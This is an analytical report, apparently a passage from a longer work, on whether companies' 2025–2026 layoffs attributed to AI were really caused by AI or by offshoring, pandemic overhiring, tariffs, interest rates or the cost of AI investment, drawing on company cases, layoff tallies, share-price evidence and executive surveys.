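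Qantas said it would first transfer the work to Accenture, mainly in India, and that AI and automation would transform it afterwards. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked why other employees had to take over the work first if AI was making the jobs redundant.

Qantas could argue that Accenture, which does similar work for many clients, may be able to standardize the airline's procedures and automate them more cheaply than Qantas could. AI would then be a real part of the plan, but it would not explain why the Australian employees had to leave at the start. Lower wages explain that more simply, and they would save Qantas money even if the AI never worked.

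The case resembles Gownder's story of companies that cite AI when they lay people off and then hire a team in India. But Qantas announced both steps itself, so its explanation is better described as exaggerated than false. The airline said it would consult the unions and look for other positions for the affected staff, but it did not respond to the accusation of AI-washing.

Other Australian cases are less clear. The telecommunications company Telstra cut jobs in an AI joint venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India. The software company WiseTech attributed its cuts to AI. Several other firms had reduced their Australian staff while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam without mentioning AI, as Duneja (2026) noted in *The AI layoff question*. Those firms show that companies can move work abroad without AI, so a company that adopts AI and moves work abroad at the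 same time should explain which job cuts resulted from each.

### Companies that took workers back

The public record contains fewer reversals of AI-related job cuts than predictions of them. One of the clearest reversals was at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank announced that a new voice bot had made 45 customer service jobs redundant. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the workers keep them.

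Unlike most of Forrester's clients, the bank had a working bot, but it overestimated how much work the bot would save. Klarna made a similar mistake with its chatbot. Both cases involved customer service, where a company soon notices that people are waiting on the phone. In work where problems take longer to appear, such as maintaining old software or checking loans, a company might take a year or more to discover that it had cut too many people.

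Within weeks of the layoffs at Block, at least four employees said the company had rehired them, about one in a thousand of those it cut. Managers apparently misjudged those jobs, but four people are far too few to show that the whole reduction was a mistake. Block's further cuts in November suggest that its managers did not consider it one.

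## Why executives name AI, and why some stopped

Most companies that cut jobs in early 2026 had several reasons, and their executives could choose which to emphasize. Critics of AI-washing argue that AI was the most attractive choice because it pleased investors without embarrassing anyone. Share prices support that argument less than one might expect. By the summer, some executives were taking care to deny that AI had replaced anyone.

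### What an executive gains by naming AI

Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution thinks naming AI appeals to executives because it makes their companies look better to investors. In the article the Oman Observer carried, she said that an executive who cuts jobs in anticipation of AI can signal, "I'm cutting-edge, I've adopted AI, and I've figured out savings." Investors can conclude that the company will keep up with its rivals and spend less on wages.

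Martha Gimbel, executive director of the Yale Budget Lab, puts more weight on what executives avoid admitting when they name AI. Companies have had to cope with tariffs, lower immigration and unpredictable policy, and some have coped badly. Gimbel told Rogelberg that no chief executive will say "I totally mismanaged the macroeconomic situation" and then ask shareholders for their trust. It is easier to say that the world is changing quickly and the company has to change too.

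In *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026), Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, called AI "the least bad reason companies can use" for layoffs. He said an employer that blames tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration, and one that blames weak sales may prompt investors to sell. But he also listed tariffs among the topics that companies can safely hide behind, so the political risk presumably depends on how openly they criticize the policy.

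If Kinder is right, thriving companies have as much reason to name AI as struggling ones, whereas Gimbel and Cohan describe companies with something to hide. Pinterest, whose sales were growing, fits Kinder's account better. Dow fits Gimbel and Cohan's account poorly, because it published its losses and a weak sales forecast the same day it mentioned AI. Listed companies have to report their sales, so talking about AI can distract from bad results but can't hide them.

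Some executives have privately admitted that they are tempted to attribute layoffs to AI. *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?* (Brady, 2026) quotes one at a New York dinner for chief executives who said, "I'd rather focus on AI than falling demand," because "you look ahead of the curve instead of behind it." Kinder makes a similar argument. At the World Economic Forum, two executives told Reuters that companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were already planning, according to PPC Land. In one survey, nearly 60% of US hiring managers said they emphasized AI because people view it more favorably than financial trouble.

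Executives may also have been following each other. Colvin (2025) noticed a shift in what big companies considered "OK and even virtuous to say out loud" about job cuts. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any workforce reduction. But she also said that AI is expensive and that layoffs can offset the cost, so some of the companies that cite AI may be telling the truth.

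An incentive to name AI makes the explanation less informative, though it doesn't show that any particular company is lying. Suppose 100 companies lay people off, 20 of them because of AI, and all 20 say so. If 10 of the other 80 also blame AI, two thirds of the AI explanations are true. If 40 do, only a third are true.

### Do investors reward companies for blaming AI?

Pinterest, Dow and Block all named AI when they announced their cuts, but their share prices moved in different directions:

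| Company and date | Share price | Share of staff cut | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, 27 January | Down 9.6% | Less than 15% | Office closures; restructuring costs of up to $45 million |
| Dow, 29 January | Down 5.8% in the morning | 13% | Quarterly loss; weak sales forecast; restructuring costs of up to $1.5 billion |
| Block, 26 February | Up sharply | About 40% | Annual results; forecast of 54% growth in adjusted operating income |

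*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes Block's rise as a jump. The rise does not prove that investors believed what the company said about AI, because they may simply have welcomed the savings.

Dow's fall is just as hard to interpret. According to Reuters, its quarterly loss of 34 cents per share was smaller than the 46 cents analysts had expected, but its sales forecast was 9% below their estimate. Pinterest had less other news of its own, but the day before, Meta had finished opening its Threads network to advertisers worldwide, which gave Pinterest's shareholders another reason to worry about competition. They may also have taken layoffs at a growing company as a sign that its managers expected slower growth.

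Even without these complications, three cases could not settle the question, because they don't show how investors would have reacted if the same company had announced the same cuts and given another reason. Without any mention of AI, Dow's shares might have fallen by 8% that morning, or by only 4%.

Researchers usually approach such questions with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the announcement, given what the whole market did, and subtract that from the actual change:

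abnormal return = actual return − expected return

For example, if a share falls 3% on a day when the market's movement would suggest a 1% fall, the abnormal return is −2%. Averaging over many companies cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news. Researchers could test whether naming AI helps by comparing the average abnormal return for layoffs attributed to AI with the average for similar layoffs explained in other ways.

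In late 2025, analysts at Goldman Sachs matched layoff announcements with companies' earnings reports and share prices, according to Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*. In the past, investors had tended to buy shares when a company presented layoffs as a strategic restructuring and sell them when the cause was falling sales. This time, shares fell by an average of 2% even when companies gave reassuring reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Shares of companies that cited restructurings fell even more, though the two groups seem to overlap.

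HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes the same 2% as underperformance against the broader market. This is a different measure, since a share that rises 1% while the market rises 3% has underperformed without falling. Clifford does not say how many companies Goldman included or over how many days it measured the returns. Goldman's category also included automation in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI.

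Goldman's analysts concluded that investors did not believe the companies' explanations. These companies' investment spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster than those of similar companies in their industries, while their profits had grown more slowly. That could mean they were hiding financial trouble. But a company that cuts jobs to fund AI would probably also invest and borrow heavily, so investors may have believed the explanation and disliked the plan.

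Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues analyzed hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average stock return after AI-related layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the returns were negative or close to zero. Ma suggests that the layoffs have hidden costs that cancel out their benefits. However, these results are roughly what one would expect if the announcements had no effect, since about half of the returns would be negative by chance and some of the others would be close to zero. Ma's article omits the number of days the returns cover and any comparison with returns after other layoffs.

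CNBC tracked share prices for longer, at 23 companies in the S&P 500 index that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). On 15 May 2026, 13 of the 23 were trading below their price on the day they announced the cuts. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, with Nike down about 35% and Salesforce about 32%. In Taiwan, TechNews headlined its report on the tally *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), or "Has cutting costs with AI become box-office poison?"

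The tally is too weak to support that. A fair coin would come up heads at least 13 times in 23 tosses about a third of the time. The 25% figure also leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. If those had risen by an average of 32.5%, the average change for all 23 would be zero:

13 × (−25%) + 10 × 32.5% = 0

The tally has no comparison group either, and months of other news affected each share price.

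The evidence suggests that investors don't reliably reward companies for blaming layoffs on AI. This is consistent with Cohan's claim that AI was merely the least bad reason to give. If a company's shares would have fallen 6% after it blamed weak sales, a 2% fall after it blamed AI is a good result for its executives. Executives also act on how they expect investors to react, and their expectations may be out of date. Brady argued in January that talk of AI can excite investors, and noted that UPS shares rose 8% on the day the company announced 48,000 job cuts. But UPS had spoken of a "strategic shift", so the example suggests that investors sometimes welcome layoffs even when the company doesn't mention AI.

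### What it costs to name AI

Brady thought that linking AI to job cuts could also motivate employees, as "code for telling everyone to learn it". But in millions of reviews on the job site Glassdoor, Ma found that employees' comments about AI became much more negative after their companies announced AI-related layoffs. The harshest comments were about job security. Wei Cai of Columbia Business School also links generative AI to greater job insecurity and lower staff ratings of chief executives.

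Ma also found that companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, and argues that AI layoffs therefore undermine the gains managers want from AI. That part of the argument is weaker, because employees at a productive company may have fewer reasons to complain. The drop in sentiment after layoffs is better evidence, since it comes from comparing comments before and after the announcements.

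Exaggeration seems to make the distrust worse. At companies where leaders' talk about AI outpaced its implementation, 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative, according to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), compared with 12.6% where both were strong and 7.2% where implementation was ahead. An employer that claims AI has replaced people when it hasn't may therefore lose more of its employees' trust than one that uses AI heavily and says little about it. However, these figures cover all talk about AI, not only explanations for layoffs.

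Fear of replacement was the most common complaint in Glassdoor reviews critical of AI, at 20%, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. A quarter of the reviewers who listed AI as a drawback of their job also mentioned layoffs.

The wider public is worried too. In an August 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll, 61% of US adults said AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected more. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reports these figures and quotes Andy Challenger, whose firm counts the announced cuts, warning that a reputation for "working hard to replace employees with software" can taint a company. That reputation may make it harder to recruit, including the AI engineers the company says it needs.

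Naming AI can also create legal problems. In the United States, a company that misleads investors about its use of AI may break securities law. In Europe, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026), a revised directive will require employers to consult workers before AI-related job cuts, with financial penalties for those that don't. An employer that had publicly blamed AI would find it hard to argue that this duty did not apply.

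Using AI to decide whom to lay off carries a separate risk. In July 2026, Fortune published a report that 26 Meta employees had accused the company's chief executive of using AI to target layoffs at workers on medical, parental or family leave. The accusation would be just as serious if Meta had never mentioned AI when explaining the layoffs.

### The change of message in August 2026

On 20 August, Axios reported that chief executives were becoming more careful about linking AI to job cuts. It cited much blunter earlier examples, including Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who said in 2025 that AI had helped reduce the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". As recently as May 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs while its chief executive described plans for smaller, "AI-native" teams.

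Axios contrasted these statements with three recent ones:

- Etsy, an online marketplace, cut 220 jobs in August. Chief executive Kruti Patel Goyal said the cuts "weren't driven by AI", but that AI was changing the skills Etsy needed.
- Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers directly, cut 20% of its staff in July. Chief executive Jack Conte said this was not based on a belief that AI could replace people, but that AI had "fundamentally transformed" how the company worked.
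- Microsoft eliminated 4,800 roles in July. Amy Coleman, its chief people officer, said these were "not being replaced by AI", but that AI was changing how people worked.

Etsy chose this wording deliberately. A spokesperson told Axios that it wanted to acknowledge "two truths": that it was not replacing people, and that employees needed new skills as AI use became expected. The spokesperson added that leaders had to be specific to avoid looking like "just one of the many". Etsy evidently thought that by August, blaming AI would make it look like an imitator.

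Despite the three denials, AI could have played a different part in each case. Etsy's denial is the broadest, and Goyal also ruled out cost-cutting, according to Human Resources Director's *Not AI-driven* (2026). But Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) describes how Etsy redesigned roles and assessed employees against the new requirements before choosing whom to dismiss. If those requirements included skill with AI tools, some engineers may have lost their jobs because of AI even though no software took over their work.

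Coleman's statement about Microsoft rules out AI having replaced the workers, but leaves open the possibility that the company cut jobs to pay for AI. Conte's denial is also consistent with The American Bazaar's headline, *Patreon CEO announces 20% layoffs due to rapid market changes, including AI* (2026). AI can change a company's market without doing its employees' work, as happened with the education company Chegg.

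Three companies are too few to establish a general trend. Jassy had denied that AI was behind Amazon's layoffs as early as October 2025. But the chief executive of Wix, which makes website-building software, said its job cuts were directly due to AI, as reported in Ragan's *Cloudflare CEO says company doesn’t need ‘measurers’*.

Companies that sell AI had softened their message too. In June, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called himself and his team "pretty wrong" about AI's effect on white-collar work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned of heavy losses of office jobs but now said that cheaper AI could create new demand for workers. Gizmodo described the industry's change of tone as a move from "meet your replacement" to "meet your new coworker". Both men may have changed their minds because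 of new evidence, but they also had a reason to sound reassuring, since their companies were expecting to go public while many consumers were hostile to AI.

### Are companies now hiding AI's part?

An executive who fears angry employees more than disappointed investors has a reason to play down AI's role in layoffs. Some companies have probably begun to do this, though there is little public evidence. Block may be one of them, since it explained its November layoffs without specifically mentioning AI.

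Since March 2025, New York has let employers cite "technological innovation or automation" as a reason on the layoff notices that the law requires. Wired found that none of 160 companies had done so, Rumage reported. The group included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had talked about AI efficiencies elsewhere. These companies may have understated AI's role to the state or overstated it to investors, and the notices alone can't show which.

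A company's own records could show whether AI replaced the workers it laid off. Suppose a bank has 300 support staff who answer 60,000 customer requests a month. An AI agent starts resolving 30,000 of those requests, and two months later the bank dismisses 120 people to "simplify its structure". If customers still send as many requests and get answers as quickly, and the bank has hired no contractors, AI has probably taken over most of the work those people did. The bank would then be describing their replacement by AI as a reorganization. But if the AI agent resolves only 2,000 requests and a call center in another country answers the rest, the bank is right not to blame AI.

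Without such records, outsiders can look for contradictions. A company might tell investors that AI has halved its finance department's work, then a month later tell the staff it lays off from that department that AI had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can also check job advertisements. If the company never advertises the same jobs again and the department still gets its work done, AI is more likely to have replaced the workers, though the company may have already been overstaffed.

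The count of AI-attributed cuts also depends on what executives say. If they become reluctant to name AI, the count could fall even as AI eliminates more jobs. The lull from August to October fits such reluctance, but the rebound in November suggests that many employers were still willing to blame AI.

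## Overhiring, tariffs, interest rates and the cost of AI as causes of layoffs

People who doubt that AI caused a layoff in 2026 usually blame overhiring during the pandemic, tariffs, high interest rates or the cost of AI itself. Several of these can affect the same company. For example, it may have hired too many people in 2021, paid more interest on its loans since 2022 and started buying AI chips in 2025.

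### Overhiring during the pandemic

During the pandemic, people worked, shopped and socialized online more, and technology companies hired quickly to meet the demand. Roger Lee, who created the layoff tracker Layoffs.fyi, dates this growth from late 2020 to the end of 2021. Low interest rates helped by making it cheap for companies to raise money. According to *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026), both trends reversed in early 2022. Companies that had planned for more growth then had more staff than they needed.

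Block more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2022, to 12,430 people, according to Intelligibberish's *AI-Washing* (2026). Even after laying off 4,000 people in February 2026, it was about 50% larger than in 2019. Amazon had about 650,000 employees at the start of 2019 and around 1.6 million after its pandemic hiring, Axios reported. Part of that growth came before the pandemic, and most of the staff do manual work, but Amazon has said that it overhired, according to Hallam's *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (2026).

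Layoffs began in early 2022, mostly at startups, and reached the large companies late that year. Layoffs.fyi gives these totals for technology companies worldwide:

| Year | People laid off | Companies | Average per company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 164,969 | 1,061 | 155 |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 1,186 | 221 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,549 | 257 | 477 |
| 2026, to early September | 123,305 | 289 | 427 |
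| Total | 826,427 | | |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from NerdWallet (2024), the 2024 and 2025 figures from Helhoski and VanderKnyff, and the 2026 figures from Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). The total had passed 700,000 by the end of 2025.

These totals are rough. The job platform TrueUp counted about 246,000 technology layoffs in 2025, twice as many as Layoffs.fyi did, according to CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). Counts for single companies also differ. Helhoski and VanderKnyff put Oracle's 2026 layoffs at 30,000, while IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) put them at 25,254.

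### Why would a correction still be running in 2026?

A startup that runs out of money has to cut jobs at once, but a large, profitable company can afford to keep unneeded staff for years. The Layoffs.fyi figures fit this explanation. From 2023 to 2025, the number of companies laying people off fell by 78%, while the average layoff more than doubled in size. Most companies seem to have finished correcting their overhiring, leaving a small number of large ones still cutting jobs.

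Weak hiring can also slow the correction of overhiring. In 2021 programmers changed jobs often, so a company could shrink by not replacing those who left. By October 2025 employers were barely hiring, according to Axios. People who can't find another job tend to stay where they are, so fewer leave on their own.

Early layoffs did not always undo much of the hiring, either. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, dismissed more than 1,000 people in 2022 and said it would still be larger than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2023). Meta's layoffs give an idea of its size at two dates, because news reports gave both the number of jobs and the share of the workforce:

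- November 2022: 11,000 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 84,600 employees
- April 2026: 8,000 ÷ 0.10 = 80,000 employees

Meta laid off at least 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, which should have left it with about 64,000, and it had added roughly 16,000 since. In April 2026 it also closed 6,000 open positions, so it had been planning to hire more. Those vacancies suggest that Meta was no longer struggling with overhiring from 2021, though it may have had too many of the wrong kinds of staff.

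The rise in layoffs in 2026 is also hard to explain by overhiring. Each round of layoffs reduces the surplus of staff, so layoffs caused by overhiring should decline over time. The Layoffs.fyi total did fall in 2024 and again in 2025, but *2026 Tech Layoffs Already Exceed the 2025 Total* (Semjonova, 2026) reports that by early August the 2026 total had passed the total for all of 2025. TrueUp's figures also rose, from an average of 20,500 a month in 2025 to at least 27,000 a month in early 2026.

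Something must have made companies less willing to keep people they had kept through 2025. AI is one possibility, either because the tools had improved or because companies wanted the money to pay for them. If so, overhiring would help explain how many people a company could spare, and AI would explain why it dismissed them in 2026. A company that cited only AI, or a critic who cited only overhiring, would then be exaggerating.

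In late 2025, Andy Challenger said that some industries were correcting after the pandemic boom while AI adoption, weaker spending and rising costs were leading companies to save money, Fortune reported. In his firm's year-end report, by Blumenfeld, Challenger attributed job losses in technology to the industry's rapid move to AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade".

The firm's tally cannot show how much each cause contributed, or whether overhiring caused more or fewer layoffs than AI, because overhiring is not among its 28 reasons for 2025. If an employer admits it hired too many people, the firm presumably files the cuts under restructuring or cost-cutting.

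Overhiring is also a less convincing explanation for job cuts outside technology. Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate were both planning smaller workforces in late 2026 with the help of automation or AI, according to CFi.CN. Neither company sells the kind of online service that boomed in 2021.

### How tariffs can cost jobs

A tariff is a tax on imports, and the importing company pays it. If a bicycle maker buys $10 million worth of frames abroad each year, a 25% tariff adds $2.5 million to its annual costs. The company can raise its prices and risk losing customers, accept a lower profit, or cut other costs. Dismissing 40 workers who each cost $62,500 a year would save the full $2.5 million.

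Uncertainty about tariffs can also reduce employment. If the tariff on bicycle frames could be 10% or 50% by next spring, a bicycle maker can't tell whether it will need a second assembly line, so it may leave vacancies unfilled until it knows. Counts of announced job cuts don't include those vacancies.

Retailers and manufacturers import a lot, so tariffs are a plausible cause of their cuts. Blumenfeld's year-end report listed "tariff uncertainty" among the problems facing retailers, which announced 92,989 job cuts in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. In Blumenfeld's report for April 2026, Andy Challenger named tariffs, the war in Iran, automation and AI, and changing consumer behavior as pressures on manufacturers. Industrial goods manufacturers had announced 7,799 cuts by then, 71% more than a year earlier.

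Tariffs explain the overall pattern of 2026 less well. According to Blumenfeld's November report, retailers announced 77% fewer cuts from January to November than a year earlier, while technology companies announced 16% more. If tariffs had been the main cause, one would expect the opposite. Retailers may already have made the cuts they needed in 2025, but that would not explain the increase in technology.

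### Fewer than 8,000 cuts for tariffs, more than 54,000 for AI

The Guardian's article on AI-washing contrasted the 54,836 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025 with the 7,908 they blamed on tariffs, a ratio of about seven to one. This looks suspicious, because tariffs were already raising costs for many companies, while critics doubted that many had working AI systems. Employers might have been blaming AI for cuts that tariffs had caused.

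The way the firm classifies cuts offers a simpler explanation. It gives each job only one reason, and in 2025 it filed 253,206 cuts under market and economic conditions. Axios described this category as employers waiting out uncertainty over tariffs and inflation. Some of those cuts could easily have been due to tariffs, and it is possible to work out how many it would take for tariffs to equal AI:

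(54,836 − 7,908) ÷ 253,206 ≈ 18.5%

So if tariffs were the main cause of just under a fifth of the cuts in that category, they caused as many cuts as employers attributed to AI. The seven-to-one ratio would then be weak evidence about employers' honesty, because it could arise without any of them lying about AI.

Employers who wanted to hide the effect of tariffs because they feared the political risk Peter Cohan described could also have blamed "market conditions", an explanation that is vague, often true and safer than AI. Fear of the administration may therefore explain why the tariff figure is so low, but not why the AI figure is high.

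The two figures also probably come from different kinds of companies. Software companies often cite AI but import relatively little apart from computer equipment, so one that sells advertising on its own website, for example, has no large tariff bill to hide.

Still, attributing job cuts to AI can obscure the effects of foreign trade in particular cases. Chemical companies announced 4,975 cuts from January to April 2026. Andy Challenger said that AI was the main reason they gave, but that foreign competition was also leading them to cut jobs. Dow's 4,500 cuts must account for most of that total, so Challenger's firm evidently counted them under AI, a category that doesn't reflect foreign competition or Dow's financial losses.

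The Guardian's contrast shows that employers rarely name tariffs as a reason for layoffs, but not that they blame AI for layoffs that tariffs caused. A better test would compare companies in the same industry that import a lot with those that import little. If the heavy importers blamed AI more often without using it more, some of them would probably be hiding the cost of tariffs.

### Interest rates

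Higher interest rates make it more expensive for companies to grow. A company that borrows $500 million pays $10 million a year in interest at 2% and $35 million at 7%. The extra $25 million would pay for 100 employees who each cost $250,000 a year.

Rates also affect companies that have no loans, because investors value distant profits less when they can earn more elsewhere. Take a startup that expects to make a single profit of $100 million in ten years. What that profit is worth today depends on the annual return investors want:

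- At 1%: $100 million ÷ 1.01^10 ≈ $91 million
- At 5%: $100 million ÷ 1.05^10 ≈ $61 million

The startup's prospects are the same in both cases, but at 5% investors will pay about a third less for them. The startup can therefore raise less money and hire fewer people.

The order of events in 2022 fits this explanation. Startups, which depend on investors' money, began layoffs early in the year, and larger companies with their own profits followed months later. US job openings also fell by about 36%, from roughly 12.1 million in early 2022 to 7.7 million in late 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The fall began before the excitement about generative AI, so AI cannot have started it, though it could have contributed later. Openings might have fallen anyway as the post-pandemic rush to rehire ended.

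Interest rates don't easily explain why large technology companies cut jobs in 2026. US shares had returned about 48% over the same period, which would be surprising if expensive borrowing had left most big companies short of money. Amazon and Meta were also investing huge sums while they cut jobs, and a company that could not afford its staff because of interest rates would be unlikely to spend billions on data centers. Rates had also been higher for about four years by then, so they don't explain why a company would wait until 2026 to cut jobs.

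Interest rates may still have mattered for weaker companies, some of which may have put off layoffs hoping borrowing would become cheaper, then given up. Inflation rose from 3.6% in September 2026 to 3.8% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and high inflation gives the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a reason not to cut rates. Employers attributed a third of November's announced cuts to market and economic conditions, more than they attributed to AI. That is believable because US employers as a whole shed 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But the category doesn't separate interest rates from inflation, tariffs or weak demand.

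### How spending on AI competes with payroll

AI can also cause layoffs without doing any of the laid-off workers' jobs. Data centers are expensive, and a company that wants to build them while keeping its profits up has to save money elsewhere. CBS News (2026) reported that some technology companies said they were shifting spending from labor to AI. According to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026), Meta made its 8,000 cuts to offset its AI investments and might move another 7,000 people into AI-related roles.

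Reporters sometimes apply this explanation too widely. Helhoski and VanderKnyff wrote that several companies had explicitly pointed to AI investment, then listed layoffs at companies including Amazon and Block. But Amazon had written about layers of management, and Block had said that its AI tools let fewer people do more.

Amazon is nevertheless a useful case for calculating how much layoffs could contribute to AI spending. In February 2026 it said it would spend about $200 billion on AI infrastructure that year, according to Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. It had just cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds. Suppose each of those jobs cost $250,000 a year, including salary, shares, benefits and office space:

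- Annual saving: 30,000 × $250,000 = $7.5 billion
- Share of AI spending: $7.5 billion ÷ $200 billion = 3.75%

The cost per job is an assumption, but changing it makes little difference to the conclusion. The saving would be $4.5 billion at $150,000 per job and $10.5 billion at $350,000, enough to pay for between one and three weeks of the planned spending. To cover all of it at $250,000 per job, Amazon would have to cut 800,000 jobs, more than twice its corporate staff of about 350,000.

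The layoffs therefore can't have paid for more than a small part of the data centers. However, Amazon's managers could still have cut jobs because of the AI spending, especially if they were worried about profits. When a company builds a data center, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the building and equipment, which accountants call depreciation. If Amazon spread the $200 billion evenly over five years, the spending would lower its annual profit by $40 billion. The $7.5 billion saved on salaries would offset 19% of that, compared with 3.75% of the full $200 billion, so protecting profits is a much stronger reason for the cuts than paying for the data centers.

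Layoffs can pay for a larger share of AI spending at a company that doesn't build its own data centers. At the same cost per job, Atlassian's 1,600 cuts would save $400 million a year, which could pay for a lot of AI services and engineers. So its talk of using layoffs to "self-fund" AI is easier to take literally than it would be at Amazon.

Amazon did not give AI spending as a reason for its cuts, and Jassy denied that the October round was financially driven. But accounts from its staff suggest that AI was not yet replacing many of them. More than half a dozen current and former corporate employees told Bansal that the push to use AI was hurting productivity. One software developer said she now spent most of her time fixing what AI had broken, and a supply chain engineer found the tools helpful about a third of the time. If their experience was typical, Amazon more likely cut jobs to save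 money than because AI had taken over the work. But they were very few among hundreds of thousands, and an Amazon spokesperson said the vast majority of teams found the tools valuable. AI coding tools have also improved a great deal since March.

### Do cuts to fund AI count as caused by AI?

It may matter little to an employee whether AI now does her work or has only taken, in Andy Challenger's words, "the money for those roles". If the company would have kept her had it not been spending on AI, then AI caused her to lose her job.

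The distinction between jobs replaced by AI and jobs cut to pay for it affects whether companies hire for them again. A company has little reason to rehire people for work that AI now does. When it cuts jobs to fund AI, the remaining staff have to do the work or it goes undone, and the company may need to fill those jobs again if the AI investment disappoints. AI spending also creates work for others, such as the electricians who wire data centers, so layoffs at the companies doing the spending overstate job losses across the economy.

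Counts of AI layoffs rarely make this distinction. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes cuts made to fund AI investment, to replace people with AI or to respond to changes that AI has caused in a company's market. It counts cuts attributed to these reasons by the press as well as by the company. Another count, by TradingPlatforms, found that AI was a factor in 91,215 of 163,427 technology layoffs (56%) by early August 2026, IANS reported. Treating either total as the number of people AI had replaced would overestimate the technology's effect.

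A company can reasonably attribute layoffs to AI if it made them to pay for AI, provided it says that this is what it means and would otherwise have kept the workers. Goldman Sachs found that investment had grown unusually fast at companies announcing layoffs, which fits the idea that spending pushed some of them to cut jobs. But a company can invest heavily and also be overstaffed. To tell which mattered more, one would need to know whether its managers decided on the layoffs before or after they raised the AI budget, and whether similar companies without such a budget cut as many jobs.

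## What executives report in surveys about AI's returns and their own cuts

Executives have less reason to exaggerate AI's role in a confidential survey than in an announcement to investors. In surveys from late 2025, most said that AI had brought their companies little money so far and had not changed how many people they employed. Critics of AI-washing treat these answers as evidence that AI did not cause the layoffs of early 2026. The surveys suggest that AI was replacing few workers at a typical company, but they reveal much less about the few large companies that announced the cuts.

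### How many companies had gained from AI?

In the consulting firm PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026), 56% of chief executives said they had seen "no significant financial benefit to date" from AI. PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories between 30 September and 10 November 2025, and weighted the answers by the size of each country's economy. TechSpot's account suggests that the question covered the previous 12 months. Writing about the January layoffs, Rogelberg reported the finding in stronger terms, saying that 56% of companies were getting "nothing out of" AI.

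PwC found that 12% of chief executives reported both lower costs and higher revenue from AI, and 33% reported one or the other. Around 45% therefore reported some financial benefit. The two groups must be separate, because only then do their shares and the share reporting neither benefit add up to about 100%. According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, in the newsletter Work Forward, 26% reported lower costs, which is the benefit one would expect from replacing employees with software. But costs can also fall for other reasons, such as using AI instead of a translation agency.

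Another survey soon afterwards, the one behind Davenport and Srinivasan's article on layoffs, had much more positive results. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* reports that 45% of the survey's respondents said they were getting a "great deal" of value from AI and another 45% said moderate value. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. A manager whose staff write reports faster may well say that AI is valuable, even if the company's costs and sales haven't changed.

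### What executives said about jobs

*Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), reports the most careful of these surveys. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the survey asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their own firm's employment over the past three years. They chose from five answers, ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. More than 90% chose "no impact". The share was 89% in the United States and Britain, 95% in Germany and 81% in Australia.

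Press reports give different figures for this result, partly because the paper changed. In the February version, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over 80% of firms had seen no impact on either employment or productivity. In the March revision, they reported the two separately, and 89% of firms had seen no impact on productivity.

The average effect on US employment was a fall of 0.09%, which sounds like nothing. But companies in the United States employ roughly 135 million people, so even a tiny percentage is a lot of jobs:

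0.0009 × 135,000,000 ≈ 120,000 jobs

Employers attributed 71,825 announced cuts to AI from 2023 to 2025, according to the Challenger tally. The survey is therefore compatible with AI having caused all of them. The estimate is rough, because the researchers turned broad ranges into single numbers and an average across firms may differ from an average across employees. Still, "no impact at 90% of firms" doesn't show that those cuts were falsely attributed to AI. Even Forrester put the jobs lost to AI and automation in 2025 at fewer than 100,000, according to The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)*.

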